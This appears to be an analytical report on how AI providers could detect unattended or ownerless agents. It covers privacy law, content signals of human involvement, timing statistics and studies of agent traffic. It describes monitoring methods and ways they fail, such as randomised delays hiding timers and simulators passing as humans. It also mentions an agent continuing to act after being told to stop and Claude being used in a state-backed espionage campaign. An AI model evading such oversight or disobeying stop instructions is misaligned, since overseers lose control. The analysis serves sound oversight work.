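The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A company's monthly token count normally isn't personal data, but the analyst's sign-ins are, and the use of a key that belongs to her personally may be too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that even a changing network address can be personal data if the party that holds it has legal means of finding out who used it. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, but a provider that doesn't know which owners have died has to treat them all as living.

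Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on, among other things, how closely it relates to the original one, what people would reasonably expect and how the new use might affect them. A provider that checks sign-ins to protect an account from thieves could plausibly argue that checking whether the account still has an owner is closely related. That argument would be weaker if the provider sold the results to a recruiter.

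The rules are stricter for message text than for metadata, because the provider usually handles message text as a "processor" acting on the customer's instructions. In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2024) promised to process customers' personal data only on their behalf, to provide and support its services, which it said include "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring." Under the GDPR, a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Google already acts as a controller for usage details such as token counts and network addresses, so it has more freedom with them than with prompts.

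Scoring the likelihood that an agent's owner has left would probably also count as profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or performance at work. The regulation permits profiling, but the provider would have to tell people about it, and they would often have a right to object.

Tougher rules apply when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Switching off an agent that produces a forgotten report for a large retailer would rarely have such effects, but switching off a freelance translator's only agent might. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A provider that scored accounts therefore couldn't necessarily avoid these rules by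 passing the score to a cloud company that then closed the account. Its legal risk would be lower if it used the score only to decide whether to write to the account holder, and a person decided what to do next.

### Storing a score instead of the text

A provider has to process the text of each request to answer it, so it could run a check then, store the result and discard the text. Anthropic already does something similar under zero data retention, where it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

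To look for ownerless agents, the provider could check whether an agent's instructions have changed since its last run. For the sales report, it would store a 1 on nights when the analyst had edited her instructions and a 0 on other nights. After a year, it might have occasional 1s until March and only 0s since. These scores would be more useful than thirty days of stored text, which couldn't show that pattern, and they would expose less of the customer's business.

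The provider would need something to compare with the last run. An exact hash would not match if the program inserted today's date, but shingles can still show that most of the text is the same. Shingles are usually short overlapping sequences of words, which software hashes and compares as sets. A text of 200 words contains 196 overlapping sequences of five words. If one word in the middle changes, five of those sequences change and 191 stay the same. The two versions then have 201 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 191 divided by 201, or about 95 per cent. Google lists the creation of "anonymized shingles" among the processing it may do on logs from its frontier models, though only to ensure safe use and compliance with its agreements.

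Anthropic's API also has an optional feature that helps developers find out why a cached prompt didn't match. It briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next, and it works under zero data retention. An ownerless-agent check would require a new kind of retention, even if it stored no readable text, because it would have to keep its comparison data from one night to the next and its scores for months.

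Nobody can check an old score once the text is gone. If the classifier mistook a changed product list for an edit by the analyst, the mistaken 1 would stay in the record, and a better classifier couldn't correct it later. A customer who disputed the result would have to supply the text. Hashes aren't perfectly private, because anyone who holds them can guess a sentence, hash it and see whether it matches.

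Anthropic and OpenAI have both concluded that judging each interaction separately is not enough to catch serious misuse. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, or spread an attack across several accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argued that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. A simple record of whether anything changed should work better for detecting ownerless agents than attackers, because attackers try to look different each time, while an agent that produces a forgotten sales report does the same thing every night without disguising it.

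### Customers' objections and a narrower check

Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required data retention. A law firm may hold privileged documents, and a drug company may hold safety reports that only certain people are allowed to see. These customers told Anthropic that if a person had to review their data, it should be one of their own staff. Their objection would be stronger against a search for agents with no human behind them, because a provider could hardly claim that an agent writing a report that nobody reads is as dangerous as a cyberattack.

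Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a compromise between privacy and monitoring. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the text in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the text. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a version that also sends full alerts to the customer, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's approach gives customers control over the text, but as The Stack pointed out, they still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

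Either system could probably look for ownerless agents too. OpenAI's examples of risks include an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. An ownerless agent also continues to act, but nobody is left to tell it to stop. At a large bank, an alert would reach a security team that could trace the forgotten report to the analyst's old department. But if the furniture shop had such a system, the alert would go to a company that no longer exists.

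There is a reasonable case for a narrow check if the provider stores only a few scores, uses them for nothing else and at first does no more than email the customer. Some customers might welcome it, since the companies Anthropic consulted wanted help with monitoring their agents. If a customer asked for the check, the provider would be acting on its instructions, which would remove much of the legal difficulty over purpose. But the customer has to agree while it still has someone who can do so. To cover the furniture shop, the provider would have needed to put the check in its terms when the shop opened its account.

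## Finding human involvement in the content and order of messages

A provider that is allowed to read an agent's messages, or to check them automatically before discarding them, could look for user messages that respond to something the agent has just done. Such a response is better evidence of a person than the request format's "user" label alone, because software writes many of the messages that carry that label.

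### Why a "user" message may not come from a person

Every message in a request has a role. In Anthropic's format, the results of tool calls also have the role "user". The user messages in an ordinary night's sales report are therefore the analyst's saved instructions and two tool results that nobody typed: the database figures and the confirmation that the email was sent.

Coding agents add much more text of their own. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave the same short prompt to 1,886 releases of five coding agents and intercepted each release's first request to the model. In a recent release of Claude Code, the prompt made up 0.03 per cent of a request of about 74,000 characters. The rest came from the harness and was mostly tool descriptions. Two of the other agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, put some of their own text in user messages, so software that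 uses the user role to identify human text could mistake the agent's words for a person's. Both also sometimes insert a model reply ("Got it. Thanks for the context!") that the model never wrote.

Agents also write to each other in the user role. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Before sorting the user prompts by topic, they had to remove messages that software had injected, including some tagged as coming from a teammate. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, the main agent gave at least one task to a subagent and so acted as its user.

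Sometimes a person writes the first message, but software then keeps the work going for hours. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani describes a goal mode in Codex and similar commands in Claude Code. The agent plans, acts, tests and reviews in a cycle until it meets a set condition.

Even a change in the text may not come from the customer. If the harness updates itself, a nightly check for changed instructions will also pick up edits by the company that makes the harness. Paixão and colleagues found that 29 per cent of updates changed the instructions or the tool descriptions, not counting changes to dates and version numbers. One Claude Code release cut the opening request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, and the next release reversed the change a day later. An abandoned agent with automatic updates would have looked as if someone was editing its instructions. The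 provider could filter out such changes, though, because thousands of accounts would show the same one at about the same time.

### What a person adds to the conversation

Most requests contain nothing new from a person, even when someone is directing the agent. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' traffic, labels the first model call after a user's message "user-initiated" and the later ones "tool-initiated", because a tool result triggers them. A provider would have to find the few requests that carry a new user message and then work out what that message does.

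A reaction to the agent's work is good evidence of human involvement. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates the users of coding agents, instructs a classifier to recognise such reactions, which it calls pushback. People push back when they tell the agent that it got something wrong, stop it before it has finished, or change the approach because of what it did. Accepting the work or giving the next step doesn't count. The classifier must consider what the agent had just done and may not judge from tone alone. "Now use the other table" could be a correction or the next line of a script written in advance.

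In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. If every prompt had the same chance of drawing pushback, only about one in 500 ten-prompt sessions would contain none. The real share must be higher, because some people push back far more than others. The figures also rely on a model's classifications and on sessions that developers chose to publish, about 16 per cent of which came from the logging company's own code repository. Office staff who use an agent to draft letters might push back much less.

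Interruptions are rarer, at 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, but they are stronger evidence of human involvement. The session logs record each one with a standard line that nobody typed, but somebody was probably watching when it happened. Users often interrupt just as the agent is about to act on a plan. The tool call that Claude Code uses to leave planning mode made up 0.1 per cent of all tool calls, but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption.

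Approvals are weaker evidence, because the harness may not pass them on. A refusal is more likely to reach the provider, because the model needs input showing that its action didn't go ahead. But software can approve and refuse too. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic uses a classifier in place of the human approver.

Software has more trouble supplying new goals and outside information. Anthropic found that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, such as what to do and what counted as done, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. If the analyst asks the agent to leave out returns from now on, or mentions that one shop closed early for a funeral, she adds something the agent could not have found with its tools.

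All these signs can come from someone who doesn't own the agent. The furniture shop's customers correct its bot and give it information it couldn't otherwise have, such as that a table arrived missing a leg, but they never change its standing instructions. For an agent that serves the public, one edit to those instructions is better evidence of an owner than many customer messages, unless the edit came from a software update.

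### How well software can imitate a person

Companies have an ordinary reason to imitate people, since they test their support bots on simulated customers. Many of these simulations are easy to spot. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once, while a real one asks for help with "a return under Sarah". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users are also more polite, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 per cent of their turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people.

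Style is an unreliable test of whether a human wrote a message. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model scored 998 real messages and machine-written versions of them on how much they resembled a user's. The real message scored higher in 63.2 per cent of the pairs, lower in 11.8 per cent, and the same in the rest.

Better simulators can also fool people. In a test described in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), human judges read customer-service conversations and decided whether the customer was a person. They accepted an improved simulator as human 80.4 per cent of the time and real people 80.0 per cent of the time. The test used only 87 conversations, so the true rates could differ by more than these results suggest. But the judges also failed to recognise real people a fifth of the time, a high error rate for a provider trying to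 tell whether a human is involved.

People's habits also differ by country. In *Lost in Simulation*, human users asked questions in 9.8 per cent of their turns, but participants from Nigeria did so in only 4.3 per cent. A provider that trained a classifier on one country's customers could misjudge customers elsewhere.

### Questions that nobody answers

An agent that stops to ask a question gives the user a reason to write, so the lack of a reply may mean that nobody is there. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, asked for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent, and sought approval before an action in 11 per cent.

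A single unanswered question is weak evidence that no human is involved. Models often end with an offer of further help that people ignore, and a user who has what they need may close the window. People also change the subject. *ConvApparel* (2026), which includes a checklist for telling real users from simulated ones, lists ignoring the agent's last question as something humans do. The next message is therefore more informative than the lack of an answer. A person probably wrote it if it takes the conversation somewhere new, but probably nobody read the question if the message repeats an earlier template with a new date.

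Repeated unanswered questions are much stronger evidence. Suppose the analyst's database password expires two months after she leaves. That night the query fails, and the model replies with a request for a new password. The next night the scheduler sends the same instructions, the query fails again, and the model gives the same reply. After thirty nights, it's hard to believe that anyone relies on this report. Most signs in the text bear only on whether someone takes part in the agent's work. This one also bears on whether the agent has an owner, because an owner who knew about the failure would probably fix the password or switch the agent off, though some might not bother.

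To notice the pattern, the provider would have to link the separate nights, which its records may not allow. The agent also has to ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, even with developers present. The harness for an unattended pipeline may include an instruction that nobody is available and that the model should use its own judgment. That instruction is good evidence that no human is in the loop, but someone who took the trouble to write it may well check the results.

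### Heartbeats and templates

Some agents receive heartbeats, which are scheduled requests to check whether there is anything to do. A heartbeat might contain an instruction to look through a task list and reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needs attention. If the wording shows why the request was sent, a provider can recognise a heartbeat from that single request and be fairly sure that nobody typed it at that moment.

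An agent that runs on heartbeats may still have a very attentive owner. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that seemed to be following explicit human instructions and high scores for those that seemed to be operating independently. Calls that checked the health of computer systems during heartbeats averaged 8.0. Calls from agents that monitored email and alerted operators to urgent business messages averaged 7.5. These agents are meant to tell a person when something happens. A provider could learn more from what follows an alert. If the agent reports the same full disk at every heartbeat for six weeks, the operator is probably not reading the alerts.

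A fixed template is weaker evidence than a heartbeat because it shows that a program assembled the message, but a person may have started the program. A clerk who types a customer's name into a form and clicks a button produces messages as regular as a scheduler's. A person can also paste the same saved prompt every morning. To tell these cases apart, the provider would need to look at when the messages arrive or what happens after the first one.

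### The same report with and without the analyst

Suppose the sales figures for the Leeds shop stop at 1 p.m. one day. The table shows what happens to the report, first when the analyst is at her desk and then when there is only a scheduler.

| Stage | With the analyst | With the scheduler | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | She asks for yesterday's sales, "same as usual but split out leeds" | The template asks for the daily summary and gives the date | Weak: she could have used a template, and a program could write casually |
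| Sales figures | They arrive in a user message | They arrive in an identical user message | None |
| Model's question | It asks whether to include Leeds, which has no sales after 1 p.m. | It asks the same thing | None until something follows |
| Next message | She explains that the tills were down and tells it to leave Leeds out | The harness states that no reply is available and tells the model to continue | Strong: her explanation answers the question and was not in the database |
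| After the email | She complains that the note about Leeds should be at the top | The session ends, and the next night begins with the same template | Her complaint is strong evidence; one silent ending is weak |

The two versions differ most after the model's question. The analyst's explanation comes after the database query, so a provider that examined only the query would have little evidence beyond the opening message and could easily classify the two runs the same way.

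### Anthropic's estimate of human involvement

Anthropic faced this problem in its February study of single tool calls. For each of the 998,481 calls, Claude estimated how complex the task was and whether a human was involved, and it could also answer that it couldn't tell. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering.

A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent of the calls. The share was 87 per cent for tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two likely explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. Anthropic couldn't check the second explanation because it can't directly measure how long an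 API user has been working with agents.

The study also found that 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible. A safeguard doesn't imply that anyone is present, since restricted permissions keep working after the person who set them leaves.

Such results depend on what the classifier has to decide. Anthropic put its full prompt in an appendix to the study. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a separate study of 250,000 conversations, prompts a model to pick one of five levels of human control, from a task that the AI handles alone to one that needs continuous human involvement. Several of these levels describe how much help the task requires, so a model could reasonably choose "minimal human input" for the sales report both before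 and after the analyst left.

### Why 73 per cent is an upper bound

Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it answered that no human was involved. In most of its errors, it mistakenly reported human involvement, because a request can contain a person's words even when nobody is steering the agent. One of Anthropic's examples is a user message that the agent is moderating.

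The true share of calls with a human involved should therefore be lower than 73 per cent. Let *e* be the proportion of Claude's "human involved" answers that are wrong. If the rare errors in the other direction are small enough to ignore, then:

true share = 73% × (1 − *e*)

The true share is about 66 per cent if one such answer in ten is wrong, and about 55 per cent if one in four is. The study's main text gives no value for *e*. According to one of its notes, Claude "sometimes" found a human who wasn't there, but according to another, it "often" overestimated human involvement.

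Privacy rules kept Anthropic from reading the sampled data, so it validated the classifications against internal data where it could. Error rates may differ for customers' agents, which do more varied work. They may also differ between simple and complex tasks, in which case part of the gap between 87 and 67 per cent could come from classification errors.

Because these errors are lopsided, a provider looking for unattended agents could mostly trust an answer that no human was involved. It would still miss some unattended agents, such as the forum moderator.

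### Reviews outside the traffic and busy agents

The upper bound covers only the human involvement that shows in a request. People may review an agent's work elsewhere, which Anthropic acknowledges it can't observe. For example, *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes how a developer assigns a task to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works alone on a first version. People may then comment on the pull request, the page where developers discuss a proposed change to shared code. Even a thorough review there would not show in the requests from the first run.

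Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 coding-agent pull requests that larger or better-known projects accepted between May 7 and June 5, 2026. A human reviewed 55.7 per cent of them on GitHub. The share was 87.5 per cent for Cursor and 33.3 per cent for Claude Code. Claude Code's users may have been just as careful, because a developer may have corrected the code during the session, before opening the pull request. In that case the evidence of a person would have reached Anthropic but not GitHub.

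The 73 per cent figure is also a share of tool calls, not of agents. If 100 coding agents each had a person at the keyboard and made 500 tool calls a day, while 900 unattended reporting agents each made two, a human would be involved in about 97 per cent of the calls but with only 10 per cent of the agents. Unattended agents that check a server every minute would instead lower the share of calls that involve a human. So a provider can't use the study to work out what share of its customers' agents run without a person.

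Some of the calls may come from tests rather than real work. Claude's classifications don't distinguish tests from live systems, and Anthropic thought several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. If a company tests its support bot on simulated customers, a classifier could count them as people.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions, suggest that a customer who intervenes less and less may be gaining experience rather than losing interest. By default, users have to approve each action. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 per cent.

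Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, but the averages don't prove that the same people both let the agent work and step in. Some experienced users may watch closely and interrupt often, while others approve everything and stop watching. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

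Users may also intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People also seem to keep criticising the work when they hand over more of it. Baumann and colleagues found about the same rate of pushback in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in other sessions.

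Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though a typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. During such a long turn, the provider may receive many requests in a row with no new words from a person.

Providers have no single normal rate of questions and interruptions to judge an account against. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their open-source sessions. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may not count questions the same way.

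An account's own past is a better standard. If a developer who used to interrupt the agent every day stops, auto-approval or a better model could easily explain it. Neither would explain why the developer also stopped setting new goals and left the same password request unanswered for a month.

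## Finding human involvement in timing and repetition

A provider knows when each request arrived without reading its contents, and it can usually keep those times even under zero data retention. People stop to sleep, eat and read, while a scheduler runs at whatever time someone set. Three simple measures show how well arrival times can tell the two apart.

### Three measures of timing

The coefficient of variation describes how regular the gaps between requests are:

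coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It is 0 when requests follow a fixed schedule, because every gap is the same, and 1 when they arrive at random at a steady average rate. A value above 1 means that requests come in bursts with long silences between them.

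Suppose the analyst sends her agent six messages in a morning, with gaps of 1, 2, 1, 30 and 6 minutes. The average gap is 8 minutes and the standard deviation is about 11, so the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 1.4. Her nightly sales report sends three requests within seconds of 2 a.m. Two of every three gaps are therefore close to zero and the third is almost 24 hours, which also gives a coefficient of 1.4. If the provider counts only the first request of each night, the report's coefficient drops to nearly 0. The coefficient is therefore of little use until the provider has grouped the requests into runs, which is hard to do for customers' own agents.

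Entropy describes how widely activity spreads over the hours of the day. If *p* is the share of an account's requests that arrive in a given hour, then:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the 24 hours

An account that is equally active in all 24 hours scores log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits. One that spreads its requests evenly over a nine-hour working day scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and one that uses a single hour scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which hours are busy, so nine hours from 9 a.m. and nine hours from 9 p.m. score the same. The measure also needs plenty of data, because an account with only three requests can't score above 1.58 bits, even if it is active around the clock.

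Periodicity describes how closely activity repeats after a set interval. The provider counts the requests in each minute for several weeks, then compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by *k* minutes. If *x*ₜ is the count in minute *t* and *m* is the average count, the correlation between the two is:

*r*(*k*) = Σ (*x*ₜ − *m*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *m*) ÷ Σ (*x*ₜ − *m*)²

For the sales report, *r* is close to 1 at a shift of 1,440 minutes (one day). If a person starts work at 8:51 one morning and 9:17 the next, her traffic on the two days would correlate weakly in per-minute counts but strongly in hourly counts. The provider can therefore use hourly counts to find daily habits and per-minute counts to find timers. Some schedulers add a random delay so that thousands of jobs don't all start at once, which makes timers harder to distinguish from habits.

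### A daily rhythm without a person

The table gives the three measures for five invented accounts. It treats each run of a scheduled job as a single request.

| Activity | Coefficient of variation | Entropy | Periodicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that runs at 09:00 every day | 0 | 0 bits | Exact, every 24 hours |
| A server check at the start of every hour | 0 | 4.58 bits | Exact, every hour |
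| A job that runs hourly from 09:00 to 17:00 | 1.77 | 3.17 bits | Exact, every 24 hours |
| Requests at random times, day and night | 1 | 4.58 bits | None |
| An office worker, active evenly over nine hours | Usually above 1 | 3.17 bits | Approximate, every 24 hours |

The 09:00 report can run at the same hour every day with nobody at a desk. Its entropy of 0 bits is even further from that of round-the-clock activity than the office worker's. Low entropy shows only that activity is concentrated in a few hours, and a timer can keep activity to fewer hours than a person can.

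The job that runs during office hours is harder to recognise. It has the same entropy as the office worker and a coefficient well above 1, so only its exact timing distinguishes it, and a random delay could hide that. Clock changes don't help much either, because a scheduler set to local time shifts in spring along with the staff. Public holidays are more useful, since most timers keep running on Christmas Day. But an agent that answers incoming email may also stop sending requests then, because nobody is writing to it.

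None of the three scores for the analyst's 2 a.m. report would change when she left.

### Bursts in real traffic

Traffic from real services shows that bursts are a poor sign of human involvement. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. Arrivals were often bursty, with coefficients above 1. However, requests to a role-playing model never became bursty on the day studied, while requests to a large general-purpose model were bursty for two days, then settled down. The researchers think that people were chatting with the role-playing model and that programs were sending the general-purpose model requests in batches.

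That comparison measures the coefficient across many customers at once. When thousands of people act independently, their combined requests look almost random, even if each person works in bursts. The smooth traffic to the role-playing model may therefore reflect the number of users more than their individual habits.

Xiang and colleagues also separated the traffic to one small model by client, meaning an end user or an application that may serve many users. Over 48 hours, 29 of the 2,412 clients sent 90 per cent of the requests. Three of the four busiest kept about the same burstiness throughout, and the fourth's changed only in the early mornings, when it sent very little. A provider could therefore compare a busy account's burstiness with its past level. But a software update might also cause a sudden change, and the figures would be less reliable for a quiet account, such as the furniture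 shop's.

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, followed 314,970 users of another service through 6.12 billion requests. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, and about 80 per cent within 10 seconds. Nobody can read a reply and type an answer in a tenth of a second, so the fastest requests presumably came from software, or from several people behind one account. The typical gap between a user's requests also shrank towards early 2026, which the researchers think may reflect the spread of agents.

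Some users in this study called certain models at regular intervals for weeks. Nixon and colleagues attribute such patterns to "recurring daily activity or scheduled jobs", but the request times don't show which. For one popular model, many users became active at the same moments, possibly because someone had spread a single application across several accounts. A provider that measured each account separately would miss the shared timing.

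### What a pause can mean

Pauses within a piece of work look like a more promising sign of human involvement, because people respond much more slowly than most tools. In *TraceLab*'s records of 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, while the median tool call took 0.3 seconds.

Other data suggest a similar human pace. In conversations with a reasoning model on Alibaba's service, Xiang and colleagues found that successive messages tended to arrive about 100 seconds apart. Arya and colleagues found a median gap between turns of 125 seconds in Microsoft's research agent and 146.5 seconds in its enterprise chat product. Within a turn, when the application was making its own calls, the median gaps were 7.5 and 4.6 seconds, respectively.

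But there are so many tool calls that even a small share of slow ones produces many long gaps. *TraceLab*'s figures imply that about 16,000 tool calls took longer than a minute, and about 17,000 human replies took longer than 1.4 minutes. A gap of more than a minute or so was therefore about as likely to come from slow software as from a person. Gaps longer than five minutes are more likely to come from people, particularly with Codex, which moves long-running commands into the background. Some slow tool calls are also waiting for a person. Claude Code, for example, has a tool that asks the user a question, and the call lasts until the user answers.

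If the provider is allowed to check whether a request carries a tool result or a new user message, it doesn't have to guess from the length of the gap between requests. It can still miss human input, though. When a developer in *TraceLab* typed a message while the agent was still working, the harness delivered it with the next tool result, so the instruction arrived without a human pause before it.

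Average gaps between calls can also hide human involvement. Arya and colleagues found that the median gap between calls in a session was 8.4 seconds for the research agent and 7.9 seconds for the chat product, although the research agent made nearly four times as many calls per user message. Most gaps in both applications were between calls the system made itself. Waits between turns made up 7 per cent of the research agent's gaps but 92.6 per cent of its idle time.

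Idle time can't show whether a person is involved either. The sales report runs for only a few seconds each day, so judged by idle time it would seem more human than almost any real user.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines a day of traffic from three working applications: a coding agent, a search agent and an office assistant resembling OpenClaw, an open-source autonomous agent. In the coding agent's 35,037 sessions, the median session spent 20 per cent of its lifetime running the model or tools. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. During a pause, the agent could be waiting for someone to approve an action, for a new instruction or for a subagent to finish, and the length of the pause doesn't show which.

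A pause may also last much longer than expected. One session in Microsoft's research agent resumed after 7.9 days, in a trace that covered only eight days. Someone who stopped looking after a week would have concluded that the session was over.

For 253,391 of Codex's tool calls, *TraceLab* subtracted the tool's reported running time from the total time between the model's request and the result. The remaining delay had a median of 0.13 seconds, but was at least 10 seconds for the slowest 1 per cent of calls. The researchers suspect that approvals, by people or by software, lengthened the slowest cases. Even if people caused every delay above 10 seconds, that would account for only about 1 per cent of calls. This measure could also miss a user who approves an action almost at once, because the added delay would be so short.

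Less of this guesswork is needed when a service records why each session began. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions with GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, includes the trigger for 99.9 per cent of them. Mentions of the agent in pull request comments started 29.5 per cent of sessions, assigned issues 18 per cent, and prompts entered on websites such as GitHub 15.9 per cent. Failed runs of automated workflows started 1.9 per cent. Several rare triggers, including scheduled runs, together started 0.1 per cent.

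These labels aren't perfect evidence of people, since software can also post a comment or assign an issue. The way a service logs sessions can also change. From November 24 to December 8, 2025, requests for code review made up 35,080 of 54,299 sessions, though they were rare before and after. GitHub probably recorded them differently for those two weeks, so someone who looked only at session times would have seen a surge in activity that didn't reflect a change in people's behaviour.

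### Bots that slow down at night

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, tested whether daily rhythms could separate bots that serve people from fully automated ones (Lester, 2025, *AI Pulse*). The test compared AI crawlers, which collect pages to train models or build search indexes, with AI fetchers, which retrieve a page because someone has just asked a chatbot about it. Lester therefore expected fetcher traffic to fall when users were asleep.

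ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fetchers slowed down at night in most regions, though less clearly in Asia and the Pacific. The main crawlers from Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI had no daily rhythm, only occasional spikes and dips that looked more like server restarts than human activity. But Claude's fetcher also ran steadily day and night, even though it is meant to answer users' requests.

Lester acknowledged that this contradicted the hypothesis and suggested that users might be less involved with Claude's fetcher. That may be true, but the rhythm can't establish it, because the comparison was supposed to test whether a lack of rhythm reveals a lack of users.

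Akamai's data also describe whole services. ChatGPT's fetcher could have a strong daily rhythm because millions of people use it by day, even if thousands of scheduled tasks also use it all night. A provider could not use the overall curve to find one abandoned task in that traffic.

### Minutes of human work between hours of machine work

The best-known estimate of human effort from this kind of evidence comes from an espionage case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code for most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put the human contribution at 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort.

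Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and patterns of activity. At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests and sustained several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. People chose the targets and approved each move to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operators for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operators for five to twenty minutes.

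Those examples imply that people accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the working time, which is mostly below Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated effort. The estimate may include work outside these examples, such as planning the campaign, in which people played a larger part.

Anthropic also noted that the group sent Claude far more data than Claude wrote back, and took this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for people to read. On its own, that ratio would be weak evidence, because input made up at least 98 per cent of the tokens in all four Microsoft applications that Arya and colleagues studied, including the chat product.

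The requests came too fast for a person to have steered each step, but their speed is little help in telling whether anyone was in charge. GTG-1002's operators controlled the whole campaign with a few short decisions. Anthropic could recognise those decisions because it investigated the accounts for ten days and had much more evidence than request times. A provider with only the request times could mistake ten minutes of human review between two long stretches of automated work for one slow tool call.

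### Repeated prompts and repeated errors

An agent that nobody adjusts tends to repeat itself. A provider can see this without reading the text, because the token count of the sales report's first request barely changes from night to night.

Repetition is also common in traffic that people create. In the search agent that Chang and colleagues studied, 27 per cent of the distinct queries appeared in more than one session during the day and accounted for 67.3 per cent of all searches. In the office assistant, 24 per cent of the web addresses accounted for 64 per cent of the page fetches. Many of those repeats presumably came from different people who wanted the same information. A provider looking for an unattended agent should therefore count repeats within one agent's work and ignore those that many customers share.

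Repeated errors are better evidence of whether a human is involved than repeated prompts, because a person who noticed an error would have a reason to act. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the errors last. An agent may try the same failing command forty times in ten minutes while its owner is at lunch, and such loops are common enough that some harnesses use a model to detect them. A ten-minute loop suggests that nobody is directing the agent at that moment, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent has an owner.

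A failure that recurs every night for a month, such as the sales report's expired database password, is more serious. The provider might notice it without reading any text, because each run would end after two requests instead of the usual three.

Suppose an owner has a fixed chance *q* of noticing and fixing the failure on any given day, whatever happened on the days before. Then:

chance that the failure lasts *n* days = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

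If the analyst's manager has a one-in-five chance of dealing with the errors each day, the chance that they last 30 days is about one in 800. If someone looks at the report only about once every three months, so that the daily chance *q* is 1/90, the chance is 72 per cent. A month of errors is therefore strong evidence that the agent has no attentive owner, but it hardly rules out a careless one.

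A change in behaviour after an error doesn't prove that a person intervened. Many programs wait longer after each failed request, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds. Those gaps have a coefficient of variation of 0.88, close to the value of 1 for random arrivals, although a simple rule produced them. The model may also try a different approach on its own when a tool fails.

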